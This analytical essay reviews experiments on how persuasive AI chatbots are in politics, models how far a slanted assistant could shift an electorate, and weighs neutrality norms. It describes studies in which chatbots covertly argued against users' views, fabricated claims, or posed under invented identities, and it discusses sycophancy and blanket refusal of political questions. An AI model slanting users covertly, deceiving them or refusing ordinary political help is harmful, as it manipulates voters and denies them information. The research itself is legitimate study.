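It is fairer to compare a chatbot with an advertisement in the same experiment. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video advertisement arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, while others discussed the policy with a model that made the same case. Compared with people who watched an unrelated video, the share who supported the policy was 13.5 percentage points higher after the advertisement and 20.3 points higher after the AI conversation. Models that argued against a $15 minimum wage moved opinion by 13.6 points. The researchers estimated the effect of an advertisement at 5.9 points, using an earlier experiment and adjusting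 for differences between the two samples.

These figures compare one whole advertisement with one whole conversation. The median conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot, so participants probably spent much longer on its arguments than viewers spent on the video. Still, newer models seem to be more persuasive relative to advertisements than older ones were. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between an older model and campaign advertisements.

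In the second experiment, in November 2025, models argued against each participant's existing view. Average effects ranged from 11.8 percentage points for xAI's Grok 4 to 18.7 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four models had larger effects when they argued for the liberal position. But only people who opposed a policy heard the case for it, and opponents of liberal policies may have been easier to persuade, so the difference does not show that models argue better for liberal policies.

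*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled human persuaders, including four world debating champions. Participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text and were not told whether their partner was a person or a model. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

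| Persuader | Increase in agreement, compared with a non-political chat (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | About 13 to 14 |

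None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. But everyone was typing to a stranger, whereas canvassers usually work face to face. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model would be more persuasive than the bookkeeper's best-informed friend.

### Persuading people to act

A change in how people rate a political position matters more if their behaviour changes too. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7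 percentage points.

Conversations that changed attitudes more did not tend to produce more petition signatures. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment. Instructing the model to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for producing signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

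An assistant could therefore affect politics without changing anyone's mind. If it reminded supporters of the hospital bond about the postal ballot deadline more often than it reminded opponents, a survey of views on the bond would not detect the effect. Signing a petition takes only a minute, though, so these results may not apply to more demanding actions.

The researchers who tested debaters also measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to give to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants received a new bonus, neither effect was detectable.

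### How quickly the effects fade

Most of these experiments measured attitudes within minutes of the conversation. In the 2025 experiments with 707 issues, 36 to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 rated the same policies. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

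With an SD of 25, a lasting shift of 1.9 points is about 0.08 SD, so the effect of one conversation was still close to the benchmark several months later. But the model was trying to be as persuasive as possible, with people who had agreed to take part. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

Conversations can also change how firmly people hold a view. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, participants talked with models set up either to strengthen or to weaken their existing views on housing, immigration and economic policy. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could make people more confident. If this holds in ordinary use, an assistant that flatters its users' politics may entrench their views less than critics of sycophancy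 fear, although the experiment did not test the effect of an assistant agreeing with someone for months.

### Why these conversations persuade

The best-supported explanation for the models' persuasiveness is the amount of information they deliver. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim that a fact-checker could verify was correlated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The comparison with debaters tested the explanation more directly. Elite debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, whereas the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models' advantage over coached debaters disappeared.

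Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants also rated the slower AI much lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much. However, the limits changed several things at once, since short, slow messages contain fewer claims but also give the reader more time to think of objections.

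Chen and colleagues (2026) found evidence against a simple version of this explanation. They reused the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 experiments, which was to persuade with information, and found no overall advantage. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. The researchers also had another model rate the conversations. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to phone a state representative, were strongly associated with attitude change, while explicit sources and numbers had no clear association with it.

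Those ratings cannot establish what caused the change, because a model may suggest phoning a representative only once the participant seems convinced. The comparison between instructions is stronger evidence, because each model received its instruction at random. The findings could be reconciled if modern models already give plenty of information without being asked, and an instruction to give more can crowd out other useful things. Quantity of information remains the best general explanation for changes in attitude, but a norm that limited the number of facts in an answer would be a poor safeguard. It would make the assistant less useful, and the assistant could still slant an answer through its choice of facts.

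#### The cost in accuracy

More claims can also mean more false ones. In the 2025 experiments, about 81% of claims were accurate overall, but when GPT-4o's instructions stressed information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The errors do not seem to have persuaded people, because telling another model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. But they did not put people off either. In the comparison with debaters, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how often it had.

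*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of falsehood more directly. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. A simple instruction to provide only accurate information made them far less able to promote the theories. This result is encouraging for anyone writing a norm, but the instruction would not stop an assistant from describing the hospital bond using only true statements about its cost.

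#### Arguing back less

People also seem to resist persuasion less when they believe they are talking with AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was a chatbot and others believed it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's first answer. Participants who thought they were talking with AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

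In pilot studies, participants said that an AI has either no real opinions or a fixed position, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports a similar result for politics. People were more receptive to an opposing message, and more willing to share it, when they thought AI had written it.

This cannot explain the models' advantage over debaters, because participants in that experiment did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. It may add to the advantage in everyday use, where people know that an assistant is an AI. The bookkeeper might answer a neighbour's complaint about hospital spending with a story about her mother's long wait for a bed, but she may just read on if the assistant raises the same complaint. However, the preference for morning exercise is a much weaker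 commitment than party loyalty, so Tomaino's effect may not be the same size for political views.

### Influence that users did not ask for

*Hidden Persuaders* (2024), by Yujin Potter and colleagues, provided early evidence that conversations with AI can shift political views even when the AI has not been instructed to persuade. In the study, 935 registered American voters discussed Joe Biden and Donald Trump with one of three models over five exchanges. The models' answers tended to favour Biden. Afterwards, about 20% of Trump supporters had reduced their support for him.

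That figure compares the same people before and after a conversation, so it may include changes that any discussion of the candidates would have caused. People who start near the top of a scale also have more room to move down than up. The result suggests that slant can affect views without an intention to persuade, but it gives little idea of how large the effect is.

Controlled experiments also found that an AI model's slant can shift users' views when they have not asked for it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts and their answers to a later survey moved towards that side, and most did not notice the slant. Jillian Fisher and colleagues found in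 2024 that people who consulted a model with a hidden liberal or conservative slant moved towards its position on unfamiliar policies and on how to divide a city budget, even when they belonged to the other party.

In all three studies, researchers chose the topic and participants concentrated on it. An assistant in ordinary use has influence only when the topic comes up. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, describes a field experiment that included this step. Chance placed 3,160 participants in one of three groups:

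- **Covert persuasion.** These participants had a custom chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the view the participant had held at the start, without saying so.
- **Ordinary chatbot.** These participants had a version without that instruction.
- **Ordinary chatbot, then overt persuasion.** These participants also had the ordinary version, followed by one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

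Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and one overt conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question, the equivalent shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. The overt effect is about 11 times as large in standard deviations but about 21 times as large in percentage points, partly because the 1-point figure is rounded and partly because a shift in attitude changes a yes-or-no answer only when it moves someone past the midpoint of the scale.

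The figure for overt persuasion agrees well with earlier work. It is close to the 20.3 points for immigration in the comparison with advertisements, and a shift of 0.36 SD would be 9 points on a scale with an SD of 25. So the trial's participants were about as easy to persuade as those in survey experiments.

The covert effect is small, but its exact size is uncertain. If the three groups were equal in size, and the analysis adjusted for participants' earlier answers with a correlation of 0.7 between earlier and later ones, the margin of error would be about 0.06 SD in either direction. The estimate of 0.034 SD would then be compatible with no effect or with one just below the 0.1 SD benchmark, but not with one near 0.36 SD.

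### Why covert persuasion had so little effect

The low figure could mean that the topic seldom came up. At the rates Zu found, someone who started one conversation a day would have, on average, about two political conversations in eight weeks, and about 0.4 on policy or legislation of any kind. A single economic policy would come up even less often. Participants in a chatbot trial may have used the chatbot more than that, but many could have gone the full eight weeks without a conversation where the policy was relevant.

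Rare exposure could account for the whole gap. If 9% of participants had received something as persuasive as the overt conversation and the rest had received nothing, the average effect would be about 0.03 SD. Chen and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments ensure that participants receive the message, so they measure only acceptance.

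A second possibility is that the topic came up often enough but the persuasion was weak each time. An overt conversation can present dozens of claims on one subject, while a covert argument has to fit inside an answer about something else, or the user may notice it. At 0.3 points per claim, three extra claims would move someone by 0.9 points, or about 0.036 SD on a scale with an SD of 25. This is almost exactly the trial's result, although the per-claim figure comes from different issues and models. Rare exposure would produce about the same average effect as weak persuasion, so we can't tell from the average which was responsible.

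People may also pay less attention to an argument they did not ask for. Someone who wants help with a household budget may skip a sentence about tax policy, while someone in an open debate has to respond to the arguments. In the experiments by Jakesch, Fisher and their colleagues, hidden slant influenced people when the task kept their attention on the subject. This suggests that secrecy alone does not make persuasion ineffective, but the experiments do not show what happens when people are focused on something else.

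Timing may have widened the gap further. The overt conversation came after the eight weeks with the ordinary chatbot, so its effect probably had little time to fade before the final survey, while some of the covert arguments would have been weeks old by then. If the overt effect faded at the rate seen in the 2025 experiments, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD after a month. That is still four times the covert effect, so fading can explain only part of the gap.

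#### What the trial can separate

The three groups rule out some explanations for the gap between the two methods. Participants could be persuaded on this policy, since an overt conversation changed similar people's views a great deal, and it did so without years of trust in the chatbot. Testing only one economic policy can't explain the gap either, if both methods addressed the same one. It does limit how far the result applies, because people may have firmer views on tax rates than on a county hospital bond they have only recently heard of.

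The trial cannot show whether covert persuasion would work better with an assistant that someone has relied on for years, because eight weeks with a custom chatbot is too short to build the trust that the bookkeeper has in her assistant. Trust may matter little in an open debate, where users can judge the arguments, and more when they accept a passing remark without checking it. The experiment with lifestyle and political creators gives some support to this idea.

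Researchers could use records of the conversations to tell whether few people encountered the covert arguments or the arguments were weak. The covert chatbot behaved like the ordinary one until the policy first came up, so its hidden instruction should not have affected who raised the subject. Researchers could therefore compare people who raised it at least once with the covert chatbot to those who did so with the ordinary one. A difference near 0.36 SD would mean that covert arguments work when people encounter them but that few people did, while a difference near 0.034 SD would mean that the arguments were weak. Comparing people who raised the policy often with people who never did would be misleading, because people who talk about economic policy probably differ in other ways.

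#### How far the result applies

Kalla's study concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an overtly persuasive conversation. Other writers have reached similar conclusions without a trial. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that persuasive power in experiments has not translated into persuasion in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks real-world influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest. The absence of visible effects is weaker evidence than the trial, because a real shift of a few hundredths of a standard deviation would be practically invisible in election results.

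The conclusion is convincing for an assistant that slips an occasional argument into help with other things. It applies less well to people who raise the subject themselves and want an answer, such as the roughly 3% of American adults who wanted a chatbot's suggestions on how to choose a candidate. The chatbot in the trial had to wait for people to raise the subject, but these people already have, and they are paying attention to the reply. The effect on them could be well above 0.034 SD. It would probably still be below 0.36 SD, because a somewhat slanted answer makes a weaker case than an assistant instructed to win an argument.

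## Estimating how far an assistant could move an electorate

A slant's effect on an electorate depends on how many people encounter it and how far it moves each of them. These factors correspond to the "receive" and "accept" steps in Chen and colleagues (2025), which follows the political scientist John Zaller.

To see how hard the receive step is, the researchers advertised a chatbot on Meta's social networks. One version offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the offer to 130 million American adults, about half the country's total, would lead to about 1.1 million conversations. In the researchers' survey experiment, support for a policy was still about 5 percentage points higher a month after the conversation, so they estimate a gain of 57,000 votes, or fewer than one for every 2,000 adults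 shown the offer.

People may also be persuaded less outside a survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in the survey experiment would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers then estimated a cost per vote of $100 for advertisements and $48 to $74 for chatbots, assuming that advertisements would keep 1% of their survey effect and chatbots would keep all of it. At the median of 14%, advertisements would cost only about $7 per vote, so these figures don't establish that chatbots are cheaper.

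The developer of a popular assistant has a large advantage over a campaign at the receive step. About half of American adults already use chatbots, so the developer doesn't need to buy their attention, although it still has to wait for them to raise a political subject.

### The formula

An estimate for an assistant takes six steps:

1. Count the voters (V).
2. Estimate the share of them exposed to the slant (E).
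3. Find the average shift per exposed person (S), in percentage points.
4. Estimate how much of that shift remains on election day (P), from 0 for none to 1 for all of it.
5. Estimate how far the slant runs in one direction (D), from 0 if the pushes cancel out to 1 if they all point the same way.
6. Subtract the shift that the same people's other sources would have produced if they had not used the assistant (O).

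Net change = V × E × (S × P × D − O)

The result is the number of people who change sides. The gap between the two sides changes by twice that number, because each person leaves one side and joins the other.

### A worked example

Suppose that an election has 150 million voters and half of them use chatbots. Every chatbot has the same covert slant on an economic policy, and the slant moves its users by 1 percentage point, as in Kalla's eight-week trial. Assume for now that the whole shift lasts until election day and that other sources would have had no effect. The net change is:

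150,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 750,000 people.

That is 0.5% of the electorate. Overt conversations moved opinion by 21 points in the same trial, so they would need far fewer people to produce the same total:

750,000 / 0.21 ≈ 3.6 million people.

This is about 2.4% of all voters. The overt effect probably fades faster, because it comes from one conversation, while people can encounter a covert slant again at any time. If the overt effect fell from about 13 points to 5 in five weeks, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, about 6% of voters would need to have such a conversation five weeks before the election.

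Some people ask chatbots for political advice, though few ask to be argued out of their views. About 3% of American adults wanted a chatbot's suggestions on how to choose a candidate, which would be 4.5 million people in this electorate. If slanted advice moved them by 10 points, about half the overt effect, it would change 450,000 minds. Nobody has measured that 10-point figure, but if it is right, this small group could contribute more than half as much as the 75 million people whose chatbots make an occasional slanted remark.

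#### Counting exposure only once

The covert figure does not need a further reduction to account for how few people discuss politics with chatbots. The 1-point shift already reflects this, because it is an average over everyone who had the covert chatbot, including people who never raised the policy and therefore never saw an argument about it. Replacing the 50% in the example with 8%, the share of American adults who used chatbots for information on the 2026 elections, would count low political use twice and give too low an estimate of 120,000 people.

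Suppose that 10% of the participants raised the policy and moved by 10 points, while the other 90% did not move, making the average shift 1 point. An analyst would get 750,000 by applying either the 1-point shift to all 75 million users or the 10-point shift to the 7.5 million who raised the policy. Applying the 1-point shift to only the 7.5 million would count the low exposure twice and give 75,000.

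One legitimate adjustment is for how often people raise the policy with the assistant. The average shift should be about half as large if ordinary users raise it half as often as the trial's participants did, and larger if they raise it more often, perhaps because it dominates the news.

#### From a policy to a vote

The 750,000 people in the example changed their answer to a question about one policy, but they may not change their vote. Someone can come to support a tax cut and still vote for a candidate who opposes it. If one in ten of the 750,000 also changed their vote, 75,000 votes would change. The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, and the benchmark of nearly zero for general elections suggests that the real share could be lower.

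Experiments with chatbots that argued for candidates also found that opinions on policies are easier to change than opinions of candidates. Chatbots changed opinions on legalising psychedelics by an average of roughly 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?*, but moved ratings of the candidates in the American presidential race by less than 4 points. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain noted that participants in the candidate experiments were volunteers and that the researchers did not measure actual voting.

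On a ballot measure, a voter's opinion of the policy nearly determines their vote. If the bookkeeper's county has 200,000 voters and half of them use an assistant whose slant raises its users' support for the hospital bond by 1 percentage point, the bond gains 1,000 votes. That would raise its support from, say, 49.7% to 50.2%, enough to pass a measure that needs a simple majority. The change would be too small to notice by comparing the result with opinion polls.

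### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were in the national example.

| Input | Value in the example | Range tried | Net change in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters (V) | 150 million | 110 to 160 million | 550,000 to 800,000 |
| Share exposed (E) | 50% | 25% to 75% | 375,000 to about 1.1 million |
| Average shift (S) | 1 point | 0 to 4 points | 0 to 3 million |
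| Share of the shift remaining (P) | 100% | 15% to 100% | About 110,000 to 750,000 |
| Common direction (D) | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 750,000 |
| Effect of other sources (O) | 0 | 1 point the same way to 1 point the opposite way | 0 to 1.5 million |

Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the average shift. The estimate is equally sensitive to the number of voters, but analysts know that number to within a few percent. The covert trial is consistent with anything from no effect to nearly 0.1 SD, which is about 4 percentage points on an evenly divided question. The share of voters exposed adds less uncertainty, since surveys already measure it fairly well. More and longer trials of covert slant would therefore be the main way to improve the estimate, and another survey of chatbot use would add little.

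The low persistence figure comes from the comparison with expert persuaders, where about 15% of one AI conversation's effect remained after five to ten months. It is probably too low for an assistant that people keep using until election day, because new answers can renew the effect. The eight-week average also includes some fading already.

Errors in several inputs multiply. In an electorate of 150 million, if a quarter of voters are exposed, 40% of a 1-point shift remains, and half of the slant cancels out, the net change is 75,000 people. If three-quarters are exposed to a slant that moves them by 4 points and does not fade or cancel out, the net change is 4.5 million. A developer or regulator can use the formula to judge whether to think in thousands or in millions of people, but not to forecast an election result.

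### When slant runs in one direction

As with opinion leaders, the pushes of independent advisers mostly cancel. If a million advisers each change one vote towards a side chosen at random, the typical net difference is:

√1,000,000 = 1,000 votes.

If the million people all consult one assistant with a slant, all the changes go the same way and the net effect is a million votes. A much weaker common tendency still matters. If 51% of the advisers push one way and 49% push the other, the expected net effect is 20,000 votes, twenty times what chance alone typically produces.

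For real assistants, D depends on how much their slants agree. If two assistants have equally strong but opposite slants, and one has twice as many users, a third of the total effect remains. When developers train on similar text and use similar methods, their models may share a slant that no company chose, and competition between them would do little to cancel it. An assistant that agrees with whatever its users already believe would have a D close to zero in an evenly divided electorate. It might still push the two sides further apart, which a formula for net change does not capture.

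The chatbot in the covert trial argued against each participant's earlier view, so it pushed supporters of the policy one way and opponents the other. An assistant with a fixed slant would argue against only one of these groups. If the electorate is evenly divided and people who already agree with the slant do not move, the 750,000 in the example falls to 375,000. The experiments in which AI weakened political attitudes but did not strengthen them give some support for this lower figure, though it may be slightly too low because the slant could still keep some people from changing their minds later.

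### What people would have read instead

Without an assistant, the bookkeeper might have read the official voter pamphlet, a leaflet from the nurses' union or a post by a neighbour who hates taxes. The effect those sources would have had on her views is the counterfactual. Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics, who worked on the experiments with debaters, is associated with the argument that AI persuasion matters only to the extent that its results differ from this counterfactual. An experiment that compares a persuasive conversation with a non-political chat leaves out most of the effect of those other sources.

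The same slant can help or hurt the bond, depending on what the assistant replaces. Suppose the assistant moves its users 1 point towards the bond, while the union's leaflet would have moved them 3 points the same way. If they consult the assistant instead of the leaflet, their support ends up 2 points lower than it would have been. If they would otherwise have read the neighbour's post, and it would have moved them 3 points against the bond, their support ends up 4 points higher.

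The choice of comparison group can greatly change the estimated effect. In the experiment with social media creators, the estimated effect of the same lifestyle videos on policy attitudes was three times as large when the comparison group was followers of non-political creators as when it was people who had received nothing.

The sources people would otherwise have used weaken the case for large influence only where assistants replace them. Often assistants seem to add to other sources instead. Most Americans who used chatbots for information on the 2026 elections did so partly to check something they had heard or read elsewhere. That other source would have affected them with or without the assistant, so the assistant's full slant counts as added influence unless the assistant also corrects what the source told them.

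The amount to subtract depends on the question. A neutrality norm is meant to change the content of answers, so the right comparison is between a slanted assistant and an even-handed one. The comparison group in Kalla's trial used an ordinary chatbot, which is close to an even-handed assistant, so O can be set near zero. Estimating how the arrival of assistants has changed politics requires a comparison with people who do not have one. The trial lacks this comparison because all three of its groups used a chatbot.

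### The dispute over missing effects

Those who expect assistants to have a large influence point first to scale. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the most popular chatbots already had about 121 million daily users worldwide in March 2025. They also expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form one-sided attachments to them. Tomaino began studying how people argue with AI out of concern that its biases might eventually become its users' biases.

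Experiments may also understate how persuasive models can be. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares two tests based on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's test, paid raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers from Zurich secretly let the same model post on the forum, it reached the 98th percentile at actually changing minds. But the Zurich accounts invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. An assistant that everyone knows to be an AI could not use that tactic, so the gap between the two results overstates how much more persuasive developers should expect their own products to be outside the lab.

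#### Evidence from elections

Tadepalli looks for effects outside experiments and finds none. In the 2026 midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. When one campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. In OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

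In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that traditional sources of influence mattered more than AI in the 2024 elections. They also doubt that repetition would make a small effect grow, citing a field experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

These results are evidence against large effects from campaigns that use AI, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of a slant in people's own assistants. In the worked example, 750,000 people change sides, which would move the margin between two parties by 1 point if they all changed their votes too. Polls that miss by four points for other reasons cannot reveal a change of that size. Most of the cases also involve people who never asked to hear from the campaign. Campaigns use AI texting to hear from more voters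 and only sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). A low reply rate therefore mainly measures how hard it is to get voters' attention.

Simon also argues that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing an established view is harder still. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for a study may not hold their beliefs very strongly. These points help explain why campaigns gain so little from persuasive models. But the bookkeeper's assistant already has her attention when she asks about the bond, and she may not have a view on it yet. Simon and Altay also note that repetition stops making claims more believable when people distrust the source. This is reassuring about anonymous accounts, but less so about an assistant that someone has trusted for two years.

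Linch rates current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, and gives the missing effects more weight than the experiments. But that rating covers a much wider set of abilities, such as building relationships and spreading new ideologies. Experiments are the better guide to how far a slanted answer to a direct question moves the people who read it, because the missing effects better reflect how rarely campaigns get people to read anything.

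#### Resistance to AI persuasion

People may also resist political AI because they disapprove of it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name an issue they cared about. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign aimed to inform or persuade them and whether they would talk to a person or a chatbot.

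Participants rated outreach by AI as less acceptable than outreach by a person, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.55 points in the United Kingdom. They also trusted the organisation behind the AI outreach less, but in both countries they were no less willing to take part. In the United Kingdom, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to talking with AI, so chatbots might reach some voters whom canvassers miss. Participants were reacting to a stranger's campaign, and people may judge an assistant they chose themselves more favourably.

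Suspicion of bias directly reduces persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28%. People who saw the warning pushed back more and engaged less openly. If a warning reduced the effect of a covert slant by the same proportion, the 750,000 in the worked example would fall to 540,000.

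Disclosing the aim of a conversation works similarly. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 British policy positions tested, by at least an estimated 2 points each. The researchers had chosen positions on which AI had been especially persuasive, so there was more persuasion to reduce than on a typical issue. A covert slant comes with no such notice, so someone who believes she is getting a neutral summary of a hospital bond has little reason to be sceptical.

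## Choosing a neutrality norm

Before removing a slant, a developer has to decide what an unslanted answer would look like. This is hard even for the bookkeeper's question about the hospital bond, because an answer that covers both the new beds and the tax bill has to put one first. A neutrality norm settles such choices in advance. The eight main options range from refusing political questions to offering a choice of openly partisan assistants. All of them face the objection that nobody can be neutral about politics.

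### Whether neutrality is possible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why no assistant can be fully neutral. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some political movements reject. The political spectrum has no neutral midpoint, since moderates hold a position too. Silence favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can confirm that an assistant is neutral either, because outsiders cannot see a developer's intentions or predict all the consequences of an answer. People with political views write the text that models learn from and rate the answers used to train them. Models' word choice is also partly random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

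The argument about silence matters most in practice. If voters who know little about a measure tend to vote no, an assistant that declines to explain the hospital bond helps the bond's opponents. Random variation in wording matters less, at least for an electorate, because its effects mostly cancel out across voters.

The argument about values defeats only a norm presented as independent of all values. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), the political philosopher Alan Patten calls neutrality a "downstream" value, meaning that people can have non-neutral reasons for being neutral. A country may stay out of a dispute between two neighbours because it wants to remain friends with a third. Similarly, a developer may treat parties alike because it wants voters to make up their own minds. That reason also limits the norm, because a movement that would take the vote away from other people cannot demand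 equal treatment on the grounds of voters' freedom.

Fisher and colleagues conclude that neutrality is a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, an assistant can refuse, give related information without answering, present every reasonable view, or label its own bias. Across all its answers, it can treat all users alike, mirror each user's leanings, or publish its own. The market can also include assistants with different biases. Each option has a drawback. For instance, an assistant that treats all users alike is fair but cannot recommend a candidate who suits a particular user.

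### Neutral aims, neutral treatment and neutral effects

Patten distinguishes three meanings of government neutrality. A government has neutral aims if it does not set out to help or hinder a particular way of life. It gives neutral treatment if its policies accommodate rival ways of life equally. Its policies have neutral effects if they make no way of life more or less successful than its rivals. For example, if a town opens a field to any team that signs up, softball and cricket players get the same terms, so the treatment is neutral. But if the town has too few cricketers for a match, only the softball players gain, so the effects are not neutral.

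Patten argues that requiring only neutral aims is too weak a norm. A government that made one church official only to strengthen its own authority, without judging whether the church's teaching is true, would still have neutral aims. Requiring neutral effects is too demanding, since even basic freedoms make some ways of life harder to sustain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of state neutrality generally set neutral effects aside.

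Both problems apply to assistants. A developer with no political aims can still release a model that learned a slant from its training data. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) explains that never changing anyone's vote would be a bad goal for an assistant, because the assistant would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind, or even argue against them. If the bookkeeper wrongly believes that the bond would double her property tax, a correct answer may persuade her to vote for it, which is a legitimate effect. An estimate of how much an assistant shifts voters therefore cannot show by itself that the assistant is slanted.

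Neutral treatment is the most workable standard because reviewers can compare what each side receives. Patten describes three ways for a government to provide it, and each has a counterpart for assistants:

- **Staying out.** A government can leave religion to private citizens, and an assistant can decline political questions.
- **Providing what everyone needs.** A city sends the same fire service to every place of worship, and an assistant can give every voter the registration deadline.
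- **Helping each group in its own way.** A town can build both a skateboard park and a swimming pool, and an assistant can draft speeches for either party.

Patten's argument for government neutrality applies only partly to private assistants. It is based on fairness to citizens, who cannot opt out of taxes and laws. Users can leave an assistant, and American companies have free speech rights. The case for neutrality in a private assistant depends more on how many people it reaches and how rarely they check what it tells them.

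### Abstaining and withholding opinions

An assistant that abstains declines every question about parties, candidates, ballot measures and contested policies, whoever asks. This norm is easy to test, because a single substantive answer breaks it. An assistant that refuses to answer cannot misdescribe a hospital bond measure, and the user knows immediately that she has to look elsewhere.

A ban on answering political questions does most harm to people who need political information for practical reasons. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a minority group that cannot find out its rights. Zu found that most political requests to assistants are practical, so a broad ban would mostly block questions about subjects such as taxes, courts and public services. A narrow ban needs a list of forbidden topics, and whoever writes the list can use it to favour a side.

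Abstaining can also look like taking a position. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues note complaints that models which refused to take sides on the war in Ukraine were treating aggressor and victim as equals. Partial answers carry a similar risk. Fisher and colleagues imagine someone asking what share of a budget should go to schools. Replying that the current share is 30% may sound like approval of that figure.

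A more modest norm forbids the assistant from expressing a preference between contested political positions, or bringing politics into other work, unless the user asks it to. Reviewers can test this by searching ordinary conversations for unrequested political judgements. The norm protects people when they are least on guard, and they lose almost nothing, because someone who wants help with a household budget rarely also wants the assistant's opinion on tax policy.

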